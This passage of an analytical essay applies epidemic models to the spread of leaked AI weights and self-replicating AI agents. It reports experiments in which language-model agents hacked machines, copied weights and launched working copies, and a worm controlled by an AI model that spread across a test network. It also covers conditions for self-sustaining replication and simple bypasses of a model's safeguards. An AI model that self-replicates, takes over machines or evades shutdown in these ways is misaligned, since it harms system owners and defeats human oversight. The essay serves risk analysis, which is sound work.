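In the experiments described so far, instructions or code spread but the model's weights did not. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into another machine, copy a model's weights there and get the copy running. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

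| Model | Working copies / attempts without a refusal | Rate | Rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
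| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 / 132 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first step. It copies a Qwen model onto the new machine, and that model then succeeds at Qwen's rate. A very capable first agent could therefore start more chains, but whether they continue depends on the model it copies.

Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though each step used a different target. Most of these tests started from a saved successful copy, so the researchers could study the third step without waiting for a chain to reach it. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed three steps in a row without human help, on rented machines in four countries. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the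 test.

These rates are not estimates of R, because each agent had one target and so could have at most one successor. An agent that succeeds a third of the time needs more than three such attempts on average for R to exceed 1, and one that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17.

The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had a simple, deliberate weakness, no defences and enough computing power to run the model, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the experiment to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. However, they didn't adapt any model to the task, and newer models may do better.

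Guan and colleagues let a worm controlled by an AI model choose among many targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and the longest chains of copies had seven generations. About 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and 88% of those successes led to a working copy, so it needed about 2.6 attempts per copy. When one copy failed against a machine, others could try again.

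The worm clearly made more than one successor from its starting point, but as with any finished tree, a count of 20 copies doesn't give R. Guan and colleagues published a tree for each run, from which others could estimate R for each generation. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. On a network where most machines are secure, many more of the same worm's attempts would fail.

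In these runs, the worm copied only its control program, not the model, which the researchers ran on a shared set of processors to save equipment. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing the model on a machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

### The resource condition

For self-copying to sustain itself, a copy has to obtain enough computing power to run, and then make more than one working successor on average before someone stops it. If it makes a attempts in that time, a share h of the machines it tries are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and it succeeds on a share s of those, then

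R = a × h × s.

The table shows how large h would have to be for R to exceed 1 if a copy makes one attempt an hour. An hour is close to the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report for each copy. The success rates are those of Qwen3.6-27B and of the third step for Qwen3.5-122B. The times until someone stops the copy are assumed, and the results are calculated from the formula.

| Time until someone stops the copy | h needed if s is 33% | h needed if s is 6% |
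|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | not possible | not possible |
| 1 day | 13% | 69% |
| 10 days | 1.3% | 7% |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to an industry report that Air and colleagues cite. A self-copying model may be easier to notice, because it transfers very large files and keeps processors busy. Nobody appears to have measured h for any real network. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, and only some of those will be vulnerable. As smaller models become more capable, h could rise even if security doesn't change.

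Copies can also share computing power. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that copies on weak machines could send requests to a model running on a stronger one. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to be able to run the model. If each strong machine could support ten weak ones (an invented number), the worm could occupy up to 11 times as many machines as it has strong ones, but to grow further it would have to find more strong ones. So R must also exceed 1 for running models, although copies on weak machines can help by searching for new targets.

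A copy could also rent a machine instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, a copy has to earn $36 a day to keep running. For the number of copies to grow, a copy must also pay for more than one successor. If starting a successor costs another $36 and a copy lasts ten days, it must earn more than about $1.65 an hour. Most of the difficulty would therefore be in earning enough to keep running and keeping the rental account open for that long.

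## Where the epidemic assumptions fail

The epidemic formulas rely on assumptions that hold for many diseases but not for stored files or for people who choose what to copy. When an assumption fails, the calculated threshold is too low if lasting spread takes more initial copies or a higher R than the formula gives, and too high if it takes fewer copies or a lower R.

### Files that lie dormant

In the basic epidemic models, an infected person can pass the infection on only until they recover or die, so health authorities can declare an outbreak over after long enough without a new case. A model file saved on a disk can be shared for as long as it exists. Its holder may forget it for years and then upload it, perhaps because the original has disappeared or because ordinary computers can now run it.

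As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people hold a leaked file that nobody is sharing. Each year, 10% of the remaining holders delete it and one in 10,000 publishes it. The chance that nobody publishes it in the first five years is 66%. About 590 copies would then remain, and the chance that someone later publishes one of them would still be about 45%.

A threshold based on recent copying is therefore too high. To correct it, let R be the number of new copies a copy causes in one active period, and v the chance that a copy that has gone quiet becomes active again. Over its whole life, a copy then causes

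R + vR + v²R + … = R/(1 − v)

new copies, so spread sustains itself once R exceeds 1 − v. If R is 0.8 and 30% of quiet copies return, the lifetime number is 1.14. Growth may be very slow, though. If each copy waits five years before returning, the number of new copies takes about nine years to double.

Nobody appears to have measured v for AI models, but some people are trying to raise it. According to the archive *LibreAGI*, its members share out copies of the models they think are most likely to disappear. Pirate Face, a site that lists open models as BitTorrent links, advertises that they "can never be taken down". That may be true of the links, but they only work while someone is seeding the files.

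### An R that changes

The extinction formulas assume that R stays constant. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011) tested this on Digg, a site where users recommended news stories, and found that most cascades grew far more slowly than their early spread suggested. Seeing a story again did little to persuade a user who had already passed it over. In tightly knit groups, later recommendations go mostly to such users, so R falls quickly. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (2016), a review of similar studies, adds that well-connected users are less susceptible than others, whereas in most epidemic models they drive the spread.

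When R changes, the average size of a generation descended from one copy is the product of all the R values so far. Suppose R starts at 2 and falls by a fifth each generation as interest fades. One initial copy leads on average to 2 copies in the first generation and about 4.2 in the fourth, after which the numbers shrink. The average cascade has about 22 members. With R fixed at 2 and k = 0.1, 40 initial copies gave a 99% chance of lasting spread. With R falling this way, no number of initial copies can produce lasting spread, so the threshold of 40 was too low.

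Better tools can raise R over time. If R starts at 0.8 and rises by 5% each generation, 100 initial copies lead to about 53 new copies in the fifth generation, and the number of new copies grows from the sixth onwards. If R stayed at 0.8, the spread would be certain to die out.

Publicity about a ban might raise R only briefly. If it doubles R from 0.8 to 1.6 for two generations, a leak of 100 copies reaches about 1,540 in total instead of 500, but the spread still dies out. We don't know how much demand a real ban would add.

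R can also depend on how common the file already is. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) distinguishes threshold models, which change how people adopt something, from rumour models, which change how they stop passing it on. In a rumour model, people lose interest when they meet others who already know. Redistributors may behave similarly, because they have little reason to upload a file that is already everywhere. If so, a takedown that makes the file scarce gives them a reason to start again, and an R measured while the file was common is too low for the period after the takedown.

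### Holders who can't run or share the file

Epidemic models usually assume that every case can cause others, but a copy of a large AI model may be too big to run on the machine that holds it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB at four bits (half a byte) per parameter. The Geek's *Мistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* describes one such model, Le Chonk, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes another large open-weight model, Kimi K3, as impractical to run locally.

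Sharing such a file is also slow. The table assumes an upload speed of 2.5 MB per second. Its smallest and largest file sizes are @IT's figures for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

| Parameters | File size at four bits per parameter | Time to upload one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2.3 days |
| 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 5.6 days |

If holders get the file only from one another, a holder has to upload every byte of each new copy. R is then the average amount a holder uploads in total, divided by the size of the file. For a 500 GB file, R exceeds 1 only if the average holder uploads more than 500 GB. BitTorrent lets several people each supply part of a copy, but if they upload 50 GB each, R is still 0.1.

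An estimate that treats every holder as able to share underestimates how many initial copies lasting spread requires. Counting sharers separately from other holders corrects this. Suppose one holder in 20 can share and supplies 30 others on average, following a Poisson distribution, so that R is 1.5. A 99% chance of lasting spread then requires 156 initial copies if they go to random holders, but only 6 if they all go to people who can share. If every holder were equally able to share, with the same R, 6 copies would be enough whoever received them.

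Hardware limits misuse less than it limits copying, because one holder can run the model for many users through a website. People who can store the file but not run it hold dormant copies, which may come into use when hardware gets cheaper or someone makes a smaller version of the model.

### Past cases that don't become immune

In many epidemic models, people who recover can't be infected again. In those models, an outbreak with an R of 1.5 reaches about 58% of the population and ends. If people can be reinfected as soon as they recover, the same R keeps about a third of the population infected indefinitely. The threshold for an outbreak is an R of 1 in both cases, because hardly anyone has recovered at the start.

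Immunity is a reasonable assumption for an exact file, since someone who has it doesn't need to download it again, but a poor one for misuse, because a person who stops can start again. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* recommends a model in which immunity wears off, because cleaned training data can be contaminated again. Waning immunity leaves R unchanged, but contamination can then return in waves after a clean-up. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* likewise doesn't assume that an agent that has corrected its behaviour will resist the next bad influence.

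The developer of a closed model can in effect immunise all its users against a jailbreak by fixing the weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose this option once a model's weights are public. Defenders can still protect the targets of an attack. Lee (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

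*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the attacks worked on all six Firefox releases tested, which came out between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The next release fixed a previously unknown flaw that the attacks relied on. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, though a better model might succeed.

For misuse that exploits patchable software flaws, a more suitable model would count vulnerable targets instead of copies. A model that treats copies as permanently dangerous overstates the spread of an attack that a patch has stopped, so its threshold is too low. But a patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is.

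### Substitutes and independent arrival

Basic epidemic models follow one infection at a time. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) reviews research on diseases, beliefs and stories that interact as they spread. A leaked AI model competes with models that anyone can download legally. If these attract a share x of the people who would otherwise have copied the leaked one, R falls to R(1 − x). At R = 1.5, growth stops if a third of those people choose a legal model instead, just as it would if a third of the copies were removed.

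Current estimates suggest that such a substitute may not take long to appear. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that, on its general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on a different index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as the best closed model had 93 days earlier. For the leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

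The lag on cyberattacks seems somewhat longer. AISI's tests in mid-2026 put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

These figures depend partly on how researchers measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the other 29 days of its lag are the time since then. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to reach a given score often had a lucky result. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so luck may make closed models look further ahead than they are.

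Suppose a leaked model is as good as the best closed one, an open-weight equivalent appears after four months, and each round of copying takes about a month. The monthly number of new copies grows about fivefold before the substitute arrives if R = 1.5, and 16-fold if R = 2. Once the substitute arrives, R may fall below 1, so a threshold that ignores it is too low. The leaked model's advantage could last longer if it was stolen before release because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach these scores in private first.

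A capability can also become available without anyone copying the leaked file. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and limited access to it. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be a highly capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

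The threshold for copying is too high for a capability, which can become widely available even when R for the leaked file is zero. The amended model adds outside arrivals, so the capability becomes widely available when either the leaked file or an independent equivalent does. By current estimates, preventing a leak altogether would delay this by months. The delay can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

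The lag could also grow if developers stop publishing weights promptly. Z.ai promised to release GLM-5.3's weights within two weeks, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the company has set no date for the weights of its successor, GLM-5.4. The company says it will publish them once it has made the model safer. According to @IT, the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons.

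### People who react to one another

The formula qⁿ treats the initial copies as independent, but their holders share risks, such as a common host, and respond to what other holders and the authorities do.

Authorities may ignore a small leak and act on a large one. Suppose R is 1.5 while there are fewer than 1,000 active copies, and the authorities remove half of all new copies whenever there are more. R then falls to 0.75 above 1,000, so the number of active copies tends to stay near 1,000. In an epidemic model with a fixed R, the copies would either die out or keep multiplying.

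Takedowns can also provoke people into uploading the file again. Suppose the authorities remove a share c of copies before they lead to others, and each removal prompts an average of u new uploads. R becomes R(1 − c) + cu, and spread stops sustaining itself only when

c > (R − 1)/(R − u).

The usual threshold for takedowns is too low whenever removals prompt new uploads. If each copy leads to 1.5 more on average (R = 1.5), the usual formula requires removing more than a third of copies to stop the spread. But if every second removal prompts a new upload, so that the average number of new uploads per removal, u, is 0.5, the required share rises to more than half. If u is 1 or more, even removing every copy isn't enough.

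No one has measured u for AI models, but bans and threats of bans clearly provoke responses. According to @IT, the White House hinted at banning US companies from using Chinese models less than a week after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive then published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. Companies signing a letter is very different from individuals re-uploading a leaked file, so this is little help in estimating u.

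### A precise R from assumed inputs

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* shows how easily a precise R can come from uncertain inputs. For its middle scenario of AI-generated text contaminating training data, it calculates

R = √[(0.216 × 0.340)/(0.119 × 0.090)] = 2.62.

The upper numbers are the monthly rates at which collections of text and AI models become contaminated. The lower numbers are the rates at which they stop being contaminated because someone cleans, retrains or retires them.

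The first number comes from a line fitted to six estimates of how common AI text is. Most of the 0.119 comes from a rough guess that detectors catch about 85% of AI text and that about 12% of platforms use them. If twice as many platforms used detectors, R would be about 1.9. Wang, who wrote the paper, calls the values of R "conditional scenario outputs, not ecosystem measurements".

The inputs also depend on one another. Wang calculated the contamination rate for text by adding the cleaning rate to the observed growth, so a higher cleaning rate would imply a higher contamination rate. The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios change the cleaning rate without adjusting the contamination rate to match. Adjusting it raises the optimistic R from 1.10 to about 1.4 and lowers the pessimistic R from 6.63 to a little over 5.

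Contamination has to pass from text to models and back to text, and the square root makes R an average over those two steps. With an R of 2.62, one contaminated collection therefore leads to about 6.9 others (2.62²), and 6.9 is the number to compare with an R for copied files.

### Are epidemic models still useful for comparing interventions?

An epidemic model can often show which of two interventions works better even if its value of R is wrong. Suppose one policy removes 40% of copies before they lead to others, and another makes holders share 20% less. The first leaves 0.6R and the second 0.8R, so the first is better whatever R is.

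But the comparison can favor the wrong policy if the model leaves out something important. If each removal prompts u new uploads, removing copies leaves an R of 0.6R + 0.4u, which is worse than the 0.8R left by reducing sharing when u is more than half of R. For example, at R = 1.5 and u = 0.9, removing copies leaves 1.26, while reducing sharing leaves 1.2.

Wang's ranking of interventions has a similar weakness. In the formula, halving the contamination rate for text has the same effect on R as halving the rate for models. The rate for text scores higher in the sensitivity analysis (0.28 against 0.20) only because of the ranges Wang assumed for the two rates. Wang acknowledges that the ranking reflects the formula and the assumed ranges rather than measured effects.

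The epidemic model also assumes that all collections and AI models mix evenly. It accounted for about 97% of the variation in a simulation where this was roughly true, but only 29% when a fifth of the AI models had ten times as much traffic as the others. File sharing with k = 0.1 would be even more uneven.

Experiments are a better way to test an intervention. Wang suggested that AI text from several models might do less damage than the same amount from one, and trained GPT-2, a small older model, on both. When all the training data was AI-generated, using five sources instead of one reduced the damage by about 2%, a borderline result. When half the data was real, Wang detected no difference.

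A good fit to past data is weaker evidence. *A data-driven analysis to question epidemic models for citation cascades* (2013) found that a very basic model could reproduce features of blog citations that might have been taken as signs of contagion. An epidemic model is most useful for identifying what to measure, such as u, before choosing between policies.

### The threshold for harm

A model can spread widely without doing much damage. @IT mentions the argument that building biological or nuclear weapons is far harder in practice than attacking software. Copies can also help defenders. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack after the safeguards on closed models had blocked its work.

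A model can do serious damage without spreading. One person running one copy of GLM-5.3 could have made the Firefox attacks, so the damage would not have depended on R for the file.

Suppose a leak starts with 100 copies, sharing follows a Poisson distribution, and one holder in 1,000 is able and willing to cause serious harm. The table gives the chance that at least one such person gets the file. The numbers are invented.

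| R | Average total number of holders | Chance that at least one is able and willing to cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 62% |

In all three cases, the spread is certain to die out. Reducing R still helps when it is already below 1, because fewer people get the file. But to keep the chance below about 1%, no more than ten people could ever have the file, even if none of them shared it.

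The first holders of a stolen model are also unlikely to be a random sample. Anyone who steals one probably has a purpose for it and the hardware to run it. A 500 GB file is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but a minor one for a well-funded criminal group or a government, and deleting every other copy would not affect what either could do with its own.
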